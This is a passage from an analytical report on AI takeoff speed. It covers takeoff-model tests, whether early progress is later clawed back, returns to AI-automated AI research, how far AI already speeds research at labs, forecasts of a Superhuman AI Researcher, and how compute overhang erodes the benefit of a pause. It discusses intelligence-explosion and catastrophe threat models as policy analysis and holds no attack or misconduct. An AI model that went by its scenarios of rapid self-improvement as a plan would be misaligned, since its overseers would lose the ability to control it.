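A takeoff model makes the counterfactual test more systematic. You run it with the default settings and note both dates, then change the one input that the activity affects and run it again. The changes in the two dates are *a* and *b*. Anyone can do this with Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, a website for Davidson's model that also shows which settings matter most.

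One developer of the AI Futures Model tested what would happen if the compute used for experiments and training stopped growing. Takeoff here runs from an Automated Coder to superintelligence, which is a somewhat higher threshold than TED-AI.

| Growth of compute | Automated Coder | Change in arrival | Takeoff period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | Early 2030 | None | 1.3 years |
| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | About 9 years later | Well over 5 years |
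| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 1 year later | 4 years |

The default dates are later than the group's current forecasts, but the comparison is still useful. Stopping growth two years later removes most of the delay in arrival, but takeoff still lasts about three times as long as by default. This is because developers keep the chips they already have and lose only later growth, so a stop in 2029 removes few chips before 2030 and many more afterward.

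In another test, the developer changed two settings for how quickly AI learns to do longer coding tasks. Each change delayed the Automated Coder to around the start of 2040 and gave a takeoff of about 4.2 years, compared with 2.7 years when it arrived earlier. The developer attributed most of the difference to compute and the research workforce, which grow more slowly by 2040 in the model. Settings that seem to concern only arrival can therefore change takeoff too, because other inputs keep changing during the delay.

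The result also depends on how the user represents the activity in the model. *How slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute* considers a company that loses 90% of its research compute when it reaches a milestone. The analysis counts the computing power the company can use each year. Treating the cut as the loss of 90% of all past training would exaggerate the slowdown, because the company keeps the models it has already trained. Applying every new method to past training as though this took no compute would understate it. In the analysis, progress slows tenfold at first and then partly recovers, and the company takes about six times as long to reach the next milestone as it would have with its compute held constant (80% interval: 3.5 to 8 times).

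Lifland and colleagues added a similar simulation of training runs to the AI Futures Model in August 2026, partly to test rules that limit compute. The model still leaves out AI's contribution to designing and making chips, so it probably understates how much some hardware projects would speed up takeoff.

None of these models is reliable enough for its dates to be taken at face value. METR found that changing just one of the 33 settings in an earlier version of the AI Futures Model could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. In the AI Futures Project's account of that version, Kokotajlo called it the best model of its kind but trusted it less on takeoff speed than on arrival. Repeating the test with many different settings is a sensible precaution. If *b* − *a* keeps the same sign throughout, the direction of the effect deserves more confidence than its size.

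### The momentum objection

Some critics reject the idea of clawback and think that acceleration now causes more later. The Conjecture post argues that progress is exponential until a research direction runs out, so a small early gain can have large consequences. In the discussion below it, a defender imagined a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment. If that money grows by 20% a year, it becomes about $12 billion after ten years.

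Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that compounding does not make the change in dates any larger. If capability doubles every year and somebody raises it by 10% today, it will stay 10% higher than it would have been, and the absolute gap will double every year. But every later milestone will come about 50 days sooner, whether it was one year away or ten. Both thresholds therefore move by the same amount, and the clawback is zero.

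If progress depends only on the current level of capability, an early gain moves AI further along the same path, however steep the path becomes. This is true even under hyperbolic growth, where the growth rate rises with capability, although another commenter suggested that the result might differ in that case. An early gain creates momentum only if it also increases some other input.

The most likely such input is investment. In Davidson's model, as Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes it, impressive demonstrations persuade investors to spend more, which pays for larger training runs and speeds up progress. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* applies the same idea to a pause, arguing that if developers trained fewer large models, demand for chips, research, supporting infrastructure and new staff would fall, so developers would not fully catch up afterwards. Some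 commenters doubted that demand would fall much, because chips have many other uses and companies would want more of them to run existing models.

Christiano accepted that impressive AI attracts money early, but argued that this makes it harder to increase spending again later. Training researchers, making chips and building products also take time, however excited investors are. He thought it very plausible that making AI look a year more advanced would bring later milestones forward by only half a year. He admitted the question was not completely straightforward, but said analysis on paper and the previous ten years of AI pointed fairly strongly towards clawback. He had not seen anyone set out the opposite case in detail.

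The two sides disagree about why research effort grows. Growth that would have happened anyway shrinks an early lead, as in the example of the 1,000 researchers. Investment prompted by the early gain can preserve or extend the lead. Growth that comes from AI doing research leaves the lead unchanged, because AI that is half a day ahead also supplies its labour half a day sooner.

This last point weakens the hope that early software progress will slow takeoff. AI will supply much of the growth in research effort during takeoff, so most of the returned days may come before the start threshold. Growth in the chip supply would still give some back after it. The developer who ran the compute tests estimated that experiment compute growing two- to threefold a year raises research effort by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.55. In the simple model, a one-day lead at the start of a year-long takeoff would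 shrink to between 0.65 and 0.76 days by the end, so takeoff would be only about a quarter to a third of a day longer.

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, software progress keeps accelerating after AI takes over AI research only if the returns to research effort, *r*, are greater than 1. The value of *r* affects how the pace changes during takeoff, but even a fast takeoff would not show that a discovery made today had made it faster than it would otherwise have been.

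Better evidence would come from the rate of progress after an unexpectedly large advance. Progress should be slower than the earlier trend if clawback is positive, and faster if there is momentum. In 2023 a researcher at AI Impacts described a preliminary look at data on AI and other technologies, in which a large advance seemed to have no effect on the later rate of progress. That suggests a clawback near zero, but the dataset was small and probably incomplete, and the group had done no rigorous statistics. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked for technologies that caught up rapidly after being held back and found none, which is also evidence against a large clawback.

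Neither result distinguishes investment that came early from investment that would never have come otherwise. Spending on AI will be a more direct test as the start threshold approaches. If spending levels off before then because chip production or funding has reached its limit, much of the earlier investment probably just came early. If spending is still rising steeply when takeoff begins, the early enthusiasm has probably added to the chips available for takeoff, which is consistent with the momentum objection.

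## What sets the speed of takeoff: AI doing AI research

During takeoff, AI systems do a growing share of the research that improves them. How fast they improve depends on how much each advance adds to the next round of research, and on what else that research needs, such as chips and time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on both. Its 22 authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

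### The feedback loop

A company trains a better AI system and runs many copies of it as researchers alongside its human staff. This larger workforce develops better software, which here includes training methods, data, code and more efficient ways of running models. With it, the company can train a more capable system or run more copies of the existing one on the same chips, and either way its research capacity grows again.

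That workforce could be far larger than the few thousand people leading AI companies now employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate applies only to future systems that match expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's.

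AI can also help design and make better chips, but new chips take years to reach data centres, whereas a company can use new software almost at once. Most work on takeoff speed therefore focuses on a software-driven intelligence explosion, a sharp acceleration in which AI improves AI software without needing more chips.

### When progress accelerates and when it fades

A growing workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress, because researchers find the easy improvements first. The returns to research effort, *r*, measure which effect is stronger. *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so that

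software = (cumulative effort)^*r*.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient then runs twice as many AI researchers, so effort per month is proportional to software. The growth rate of software is *r* times effort per month divided by cumulative effort. Effort per month is proportional to software, and cumulative effort equals software^(1/*r*), which gives

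growth rate ∝ software^(1 − 1/*r*).

If *r* is greater than 1, the exponent is positive and progress accelerates. The table shows three cases, all starting with a doubling that takes 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues use that figure for how long better software alone now takes to double training efficiency.

| *r* | Exponent (1 − 1/*r*) | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
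| 0.8 | −0.25 | 4.5 months | 9 months | 111 months |
| 1 | 0 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 45 months |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 4.5 months | 1.8 months | 20 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, and they take more than nine years in the slowest case and less than two in the fastest. At an *r* of 1.5, doubling times shrink so quickly that an infinite number of doublings would fit into 22 months. That can't happen, and *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its physical limits.

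Chan and colleagues use a slightly more general formula with two parameters. λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time, and β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. They define *r* as λ/β, and the growth rate is proportional to software^(λ − β), an exponent that matches the simpler one only if λ is 1. The dividing line is at *r* = 1 in both versions, but above it the strength of the acceleration in their version also depends on λ.

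They set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the averages of estimates that Ho and Whitfill (2025) made for three subfields of AI research. Each doubling of software then raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. After about 8.5 doublings, or roughly 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as today.

This calculation assumes full automation and no shortage of anything except ideas. It also depends on an unusual value of λ, above 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Economists usually assume that it less than doubles the rate, because researchers duplicate each other's work. With the same *r* but a λ of 1, reaching a tenfold pace takes about 12 doublings and 23 months.

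### How well researchers can measure *r*

The simplest way to estimate *r* is to divide the rate at which software has improved by the rate at which the research workforce has grown. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts annual growth in efficiency at 0.92 on a natural logarithmic scale (about 2.5-fold) and annual growth in research staff at 0.86 (about 2.4-fold), which gives an *r* of 1.07.

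Tadepalli compares this with estimates by Erdil and colleagues (2024), Davidson and Houlden (2025), and Ho and Whitfill. The last column below applies the simple formula to each central estimate.

| Source | Field | Central *r* | Range | Change in growth rate when software doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | −13% |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | +5% |
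| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | +12% |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | +15% |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | +39% |

Most central estimates of *r* are above 1, but only one range excludes values below 1. The data are also weak. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting people who have published papers in a field, which misses unpublished work and help from neighbouring fields. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some gains credited to better software may have come from larger computers, especially since some methods work well only at large scale. That would make the estimates too high. But most of the estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low.

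Tadepalli also argues that a single *r* combines two separate conditions. AI must need less compute to run, so that the same chips support more AI researchers. It must also learn to do more kinds of research task, because otherwise the work that only people can do limits the speed of research. Suppose AI does 90% of the work, people do the remaining 10%, and neither part can replace the other. Even if AI becomes infinitely fast, research speeds up at most tenfold, with people putting all their time into their 10%. But if AI learns more tasks without needing less compute, companies only spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

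Each condition has its own version of *r*, and progress keeps accelerating only if both are above 1. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. The capability figure comes from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people.

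Tadepalli varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges and found that both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. This figure depends on the chosen ranges, and the model leaves out the chips needed for experiments, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The more dependable result is that efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than learning everything else in the model would.

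### Whether experiments will run short of chips

AI systems that do AI research need chips both to run on and to test their ideas. Nobody knows whether experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. Chan and colleagues report that Whitfill and Wu (2025) found, from the limited data available, that a software-driven intelligence explosion is impossible if they do.

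For example, suppose research effort is the square root of the product of AI labour and the number of experiments, so the two matter equally. Suppose also that the number of chips is fixed and software becomes twice as efficient.

If useful experiments stay the same size, the more efficient software lets the company run twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers. Research effort then doubles, and progress accelerates whenever *r* is above 1, as before. But if experiments must keep pace with the largest training runs, the company has to use the efficiency gain to make each experiment bigger, and it runs the same number as before. Research effort then rises by a factor of only √2, or about 41%, and progress accelerates only if *r* is above 2. None of the central estimates in the table is that high.

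Small experiments sometimes mislead, because a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. But researchers already predict the results of large training runs from very small ones, and they could get better at it. Tadepalli notes that Whitfill and Wu's estimates of how easily labour can replace compute run from not at all to quite easily, which is too wide a range to settle the question.

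Choosing experiments well also saves compute. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems are already better than human experts at judging which research ideas will succeed and what to try next. An AI that needs fewer experiments to reach the same result eases the chip shortage without new chips, but it can't end the shortage if each experiment must be as large as a frontier training run.

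### Other things that could slow the loop

Chan and colleagues list four frictions: diminishing returns (which *r* measures), limited compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and work that takes a fixed amount of time.

They expect that after 2028 the internet will not provide new text fast enough to keep AI improving even at today's pace. Developers increasingly get around this by having models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. This works well where a computer can check answers quickly, as it can for much of AI research, and less well in fields such as biology, where results come from slow experiments.

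Time could be a harder limit. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies the "generation time", the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes. The simple equations imply that progress reaches infinity in a finite time when *r* is above 1. That can't happen if the generation time has a minimum, though progress can still be faster than exponential. Ord expects the fastest phase of growth to end when developers can no longer shorten the generation time.

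The effect could appear early. In Chan and colleagues' calculation of a tenfold pace, the ninth doubling of software takes only about two weeks, while a frontier training run can take three months or more. To keep that pace, developers would need to improve AI without training a new model from scratch. One way might be post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial, much longer training on text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing models into a Superhuman AI Researcher fairly efficiently. If so, long training runs would not delay the loop much before that milestone.

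### How much faster takeoff goes with more compute

Gan, whose model of catastrophe risk appeared earlier, describes progress during takeoff with a short equation:

pace = research productivity at the current capability × (research compute)^½.

Pace is the same quantity as "speed" in Gan's hazard formula. Research productivity rises tenfold between the Automated Coder and TED-AI because more capable models are better at research. The exponent of ½ represents diminishing returns to compute, so a company must quadruple its research compute to double its pace. With ten times the compute, progress is √10 (about 3.2) times as fast at any given capability.

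The whole takeoff shortens by less than that. In Gan's main scenario, compute doubles every six months and takeoff lasts 18 months, with only about three spent on the second half of the capability range. Starting with ten times as much compute would cut takeoff to about eight months, making it 2.3 times as fast. The effect is limited because a shorter takeoff leaves less time for new chips to arrive, so the company's compute grows less during it. Likewise, the cut in research described earlier, from 50% to 7.7% of a laboratory's compute, slows the pace at any given capability by a factor of 2.5 but makes takeoff only 1.7 times as long, because the laboratory keeps adding chips.

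The equation also implies that if AI reaches the Automated Coder a day early, only about a third of that day's lead remains 18 months later, because takeoff starts with slightly fewer chips than it would have a day later. Less of the lead disappears in the simple model from the previous section, which assumes that growing compute multiplies research effort by 1.3 to 1.55 a year, whereas Gan assumes it doubles.

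Gan chose the exponent of ½ for illustration and did not estimate it from data. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, according to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.7, a larger role for compute than Gan's exponent gives it. The analysis of a 90% cut in compute described earlier found a slowdown of about six times, with a range of 3.5 to 8. That range includes the AI Futures Project's factor of five and narrowly excludes the factor of 3.2 that Gan's exponent implies.

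The difference grows with the amount of compute. A hundredfold increase makes progress 10 times as fast with Gan's exponent and 25 times as fast with the AI Futures Project's estimate. A takeoff that would have lasted a year might then last five weeks with Gan's exponent or two weeks with the AI Futures Project's.

The two figures may differ because extra chips can run both experiments and AI researchers. If experiments and labour are equally important and a company uses the new chips only for experiments, tenfold compute multiplies research effort by √10, or about 3.2. If it also runs ten times as many AI researchers, and the extra researchers are as useful as the existing ones, effort rises tenfold. In practice some of them would duplicate each other's work, so a multiplier between 3.2 and 10 is reasonable. Gan's figure may therefore be too low for a stage when AI does nearly all the research.

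### How much AI research AI now does

Using Anthropic's figures, Chan and colleagues report that by May 2026 AI wrote over 80% of the code the company approved, up from a few per cent in January 2025. But writing code is only part of research. Anthropic also reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. To calculate this share, the company sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and weighted each by the staff time it takes, but it published only the totals.

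Neither share shows how much faster research goes as a result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) finds that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. METR's team spent 11 weeks studying internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. They tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year.

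The size of the speed-up is uncertain. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Most of the tests have clear answers, so the speed-up on messier work could be smaller. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

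Still, the result surprised people who follow AI progress closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz thinks the data on Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the view that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Someone who looked only at public models could argue for that view.

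A doubling of overall progress requires a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra estimates it in three steps:

1. Capability depends on both software and training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
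2. Software research needs experiments as well as labour. If the two are equally important and experiment compute doesn't speed up, the contribution of labour must rise by the square of 2 to 3, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so after several months the required increase is higher, perhaps about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes their work about 12 times as fast, which is close to Cotra's answer. The agreement is encouraging but doesn't confirm the assumptions behind it. If experiments mattered twice as much as labour, the second step would require a cube instead of a square, and the answer would be 8 to 27 times even before the third step.

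These figures also don't show that *r* is above 1. Handing work to AI can double the pace once even if returns are poor, but progress then slows unless AI's contribution keeps growing. Anthropic is also still adding chips and staff. Chan and colleagues wrote in September that AI's contribution had not yet reached the level needed to trigger an intelligence explosion, though they thought newer systems were probably getting close.

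AI's weaknesses are mostly in judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November tests, in which models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet AI has succeeded at predicting which research ideas will work. These results would fit together if AI judges well when an experiment gives a clear result, and badly when nobody can quickly check the answer. Research that is hard to check could then hold up the rest, as in the example where people still do 10% of the work.

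### Forecasts after the November findings

The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines considerably during 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, every forecaster in the group expected it during 2027, mainly because of METR's findings.

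Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They used several methods to forecast what comes next.

| Method | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the rise in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the rise in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
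| Extend the growing speed-up from each extra point on a general capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The trends in research taste, staff reports and automated tasks leave out any further acceleration caused by AI, so their dates may be too late. The AI Futures Model includes it and gives the earliest date. But even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, fewer than 4% of simulations made in August had a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November. The February forecast therefore comes from a small, unusual subset of the model's simulations, and the group is still working out why the model was wrong. The median date moves later when the group also requires the simulations to have a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May.

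The methods are less independent than they look because several use Anthropic's data. METR's estimate would also be lower if it covered all leading companies. The forecast that the leading company will have a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is well supported if recent trends continue. The evidence on how long it would then take to reach TED-AI is weaker, because that depends on *r* and on the need for experiments, which nobody has measured well. The group gives TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, which reflects this weaker evidence.

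### What an activity must change to affect takeoff speed

An activity must alter at least one of these quantities to change takeoff speed rather than move both thresholds by the same number of days.

| Quantity | Effect on takeoff | Activity that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research tasks AI can do after the start threshold | If people must still do 10% of the work, research can go at most ten times as fast; at 1%, a hundred times | Training models in research taste |
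| Number of AI researchers each chip can run | Twice as many copies provide up to twice as much labour | Making models cheaper to run without making them more capable |
| Compute available for research during takeoff | Tenfold compute makes progress about 3.2 to 5 times as fast | Building chip factories, or limiting the share of chips used for research |
| Compute each useful experiment needs | If experiments must grow with frontier training runs, *r* may have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate | Learning to predict large training runs from small ones |
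| Returns to research effort (*r*) | Ten doublings of software take 20 months if *r* is 1.5 and 45 months if it is 1 | Opening a line of research with many improvements still to find |
| Time needed for each trip around the loop | Sets a limit on how soon one improvement can help produce the next | Shortening training runs, or requiring a wait before a company uses a new model for research |

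## Compute overhang: whether progress catches up after a pause

Chip factories keep running when developers stop training larger models. After a year's halt, developers have more chips than when they stopped, and they may be able to make up much of the lost time. Unused capacity, whether chips or known techniques, is called an overhang. It lets developers improve their systems quickly once they choose to or a rule allows them to. People who think a pause could backfire are usually worried about overhang, because a halt that delays arrival might also make the later takeoff faster.

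### Two meanings of overhang

"Compute overhang" can mean the stock of chips that builds up while something holds training back. It can also mean the gap between the number of chips needed to train a system and the much smaller number needed to run one copy. A comment on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* illustrates this gap with GPT-4, which OpenAI probably trained on about 10,000 chips but could run on about eight. The chips that trained it could run about 1,250 copies as soon as training ended.

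The gap between the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it exists even if every chip is always in use, and it widens as models grow. By the commenter's rule of thumb, a model three times as large takes nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run, so the chips that trained it can run three times as many copies. Once AI can do AI research, those copies can work on it from the first day of takeoff. A pause can increase the number of copies, since stored chips can run them as well as train models, but they would be available even without a pause.

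### The case for using chips as soon as they exist

Bostrom discussed hardware overhang in *Superintelligence* as a factor in takeoff speed. If developers find the software for human-level AI late, the world may already have enough chips to run many copies at high speed. If they find it early, the first system may need a large share of the world's chips, and adding more copies would have to wait for more chips or better software.

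In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used this reasoning to argue for moving quickly. If AI arrived soon, he argued, chips would still be scarce, so takeoff would be slower and people would have more time to adapt. If the argument is right, moving quickly brings the start threshold forward by more days than the end threshold.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this argument for racing ahead in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect intelligence to have thresholds, as when human abilities pulled away from those of other apes quickly by evolutionary standards. Even an AI that needed a large share of the world's chips might be clever enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, and a thousand faster systems could soon follow. There is plenty of room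 for such improvements, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. They add that the chips used for training can run copies of the AI once training ends, and that working with increasingly powerful AI doesn't by itself teach anyone how to make AI care about what its designers want.

The threshold argument shows that scarce chips don't guarantee a slow takeoff. Scarce chips can still slow it, because an AI with fewer chips runs fewer copies and fewer experiments while it looks for improvements.

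Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that Altman later built far more computing hardware, which they take as evidence that the argument was an excuse. Whatever his motives were, building more hardware weakens the argument, because it relies on chips being scarce when AI reaches the start threshold. A company that hurries by building data centres makes AI reach that threshold sooner and also increases the number of chips available when it does.

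The illustrative model described earlier raises a similar doubt. In that model, tripling the growth of spending before takeoff roughly doubles takeoff's peak speed. A pause that mainly stops software research has a similar effect, because developers eventually reach the threshold with larger training runs and less refined methods.

Most of the extra speed comes from the number of copies developers can run, which the model assumes grows with the square root of spending. Without the extra copies, peak speed rises by only about 10%. This supports a different kind of haste from Altman's, in which developers improve the software around a model so that it reaches a given ability sooner but costs far more to run. For example, starting with ten AI researchers that are expensive to run in 2029 might be safer than starting in 2030 with 10,000 that run cheaply.

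### Old rate or catch-up

In *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a limit on training leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or somebody evades it. Progress must then also be able to return to roughly where it would have been without the limit.

Stein-Perlman describes two extremes. Progress might resume at its old rate, in which case a 12-month pause delays every later milestone by 12 months. Or an underlying curve might keep rising during the pause, and developers might jump up to it when the pause ends. If a 12-month halt came just before a takeoff that would have lasted 18 months, and progress then resumed at the old rate, takeoff would still last 18 months. If developers caught up fully, AI would pass the start threshold 12 months late but reach the end threshold on the original date, so takeoff would last only six months and its first part would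 happen almost at once. Stein-Perlman expects the truth to be somewhere in between but doesn't know where.

He suggests asking how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if somebody had trained a model with the same amount of compute in 2018. If only a little, chips matter most and developers can catch up by using stored ones. If a lot, developers also need the methods and experience gained in between. Some of that experience comes only from training large models. A company probably does better at a training run of 10^28 operations if it did one of 10^27 a year earlier. AI progress also brings in revenue, investment, staff and data, and a pause would reduce all of them.

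Some people expect the jump to be very large anyway. In one online debate, a commenter calculated how much larger the first training run after a three-year pause would effectively be than the last one before it. Three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, give a factor of 64. Better algorithms give at least another factor of 64, and willingness to spend twice as much each year gives a factor of 8. Multiplied together, these make the first run equivalent to one about 32,000 times as large as the last run before the pause.

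Without a pause, though, the same three years would have brought the same 32,000-fold increase in stages. At worst, overhang squeezes the increase into a shorter time without adding to the total. The figure also assumes that none of the three factors grows more slowly during the pause. The critic the commenter was answering doubted this because a pause would reduce demand.

How much overhang accumulates depends on what the pause covers. Another commenter thought that halting only the largest training runs would leave about 90% of the overhang problem, because chip-making, research on methods and the use of existing models would all continue. Delaying the construction of chip factories is different, because if a factory opens five years late, nobody can quickly make the chips it would have produced in the meantime.

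The way a pause ends matters as much as its length. A limit might expire on a fixed date, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it after a foreign rival made a surprising advance. Any of these could make the whole overhang available at once, so Stein-Perlman suggests a ceiling that rises gradually. Larsen and colleagues note that if a limit lasts, or policymakers ease it slowly, developers may never use up the overhang in a rapid burst. They add that nearly every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, and that this makes a slowdown a net harm only if the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the extra time.

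A pause also becomes easier to break the longer it lasts. In an example by Gan, a rival six months behind a halted leader needs 12 months to catch up if it starts at the beginning of the pause. If it starts after two years of compute growth, a rival with the same capability gap needs only 5.7 months.

The critic of the overhang argument also argued that a pause's direct effect is to gain time, and that catch-up is only a reaction to the pause. Reactions sometimes outweigh direct effects, but in the critic's view anyone who claims that this one does should have to show it. The critic added that catch-up reduces the time people have with powerful models only if developers use up the overhang much faster than takeoff would have gone without a pause. If takeoff would have lasted two years and developers also take two years to use the stored chips, people lose none of that time.

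### A 12-month halt in numbers

Gan's takeoff model can quantify this, but the model is illustrative and its inputs are assumptions. As before, takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and compute doubles every six months. Research capacity rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every 12 months.

Set research capacity at the start threshold to 1. The total research done in the next *T* months is then proportional to 2^(*T*/12) − 1, which is 1.83 when *T* is 18. More capable models are also better at research, but that applies equally with and without a halt, so 1.83 is what takeoff requires in either case. If developers halt for 12 months just before the threshold while chips keep accumulating, they resume with a capacity of 2. The new takeoff period satisfies

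2 × (2^(*T*/12) − 1) = 1.83,

which gives *T* = 11.2 months. AI reaches the start threshold 12 months late and the end threshold only 5.2 months late.

| When the 12-month halt begins | Chips during the halt | Change in arrival (*a*) | Change in end date (*b*) | Takeoff period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | | 0 | 0 | 18 months |
| Just before the start threshold | Double every 6 months | +12 | +5.2 | 11.2 months |
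| Just before the start threshold | Double every 12 months | +12 | +8.4 | 14.4 months |
| Just before the start threshold | Stop accumulating | +12 | +12 | 18 months |
| Just after the start threshold | Double every 6 months | 0 | +5.2 | 23.2 months |
| Just after the start threshold | Stop accumulating | 0 | +12 | 30 months |
| Halfway through the capability range | Double every 6 months | 0 | +10.6 | 28.6 months |

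If chips accumulate as usual, developers make up 6.8 of the 12 months. If the critic is right about demand, a pause might halve the growth rate of compute, and developers would then make up only 3.6 months. If chip growth stops, they make up none.

Moving the halt from just before the threshold to just after it turns a shorter takeoff into a longer one, even though AI capability is practically the same on every date in both cases. The only difference is whether the 12 idle months count as part of takeoff. In both cases, people have a year to study systems close to an Automated Coder, then face 11.2 months of progress that is faster than it would otherwise have been. Anyone judging a halt near the threshold should look at those two periods separately, because the length of takeoff alone is misleading.

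A halt halfway through the capability range keeps much more of its delay, because only about three months of full-speed progress remain and stored chips can shorten that by only about half. By Gan's hazard figures, described earlier, an early pause is still better.

Progress catches up more if compute matters more. With the exponent of about 0.7 implied by the AI Futures Project's estimate, the halt just before the threshold shortens takeoff to 10 months and delays its end by four months. Progress also catches up more if takeoff would have been slow, because developers have longer to benefit from the extra chips. A 36-month takeoff shrinks to 26 months and ends only two months late.

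In the example, overhang removes about a third of the benefit of a pause. Gan's estimate that a year's pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40% assumes that compute stops growing during the pause. If compute keeps growing, the same equations give about 52%, because safety researchers still gain the year but have 6.8 fewer months during takeoff. This result agrees with the critic, but only on Gan's assumption that a year of safety research is very productive. The model also leaves out any extra danger from rapid gains, so it may understate the harm from overhang.

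The model assumes that capabilities research stops completely during the halt and that developers can use all their new chips well on the day it ends. Catch-up would be faster if researchers kept finding methods during the halt, and slower if they first needed practice with larger training runs.

### OpenAI's pretraining record as a natural experiment

Stein-Perlman wanted a historical case in which an input like training compute had grown steadily until an outside event paused it, but doubted that a good one existed. OpenAI may since have provided an imperfect one. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

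Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts unseen text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns some probability to "chocolate" coming next. The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, and the pretraining loss is the average over all tokens. A model that gave each correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

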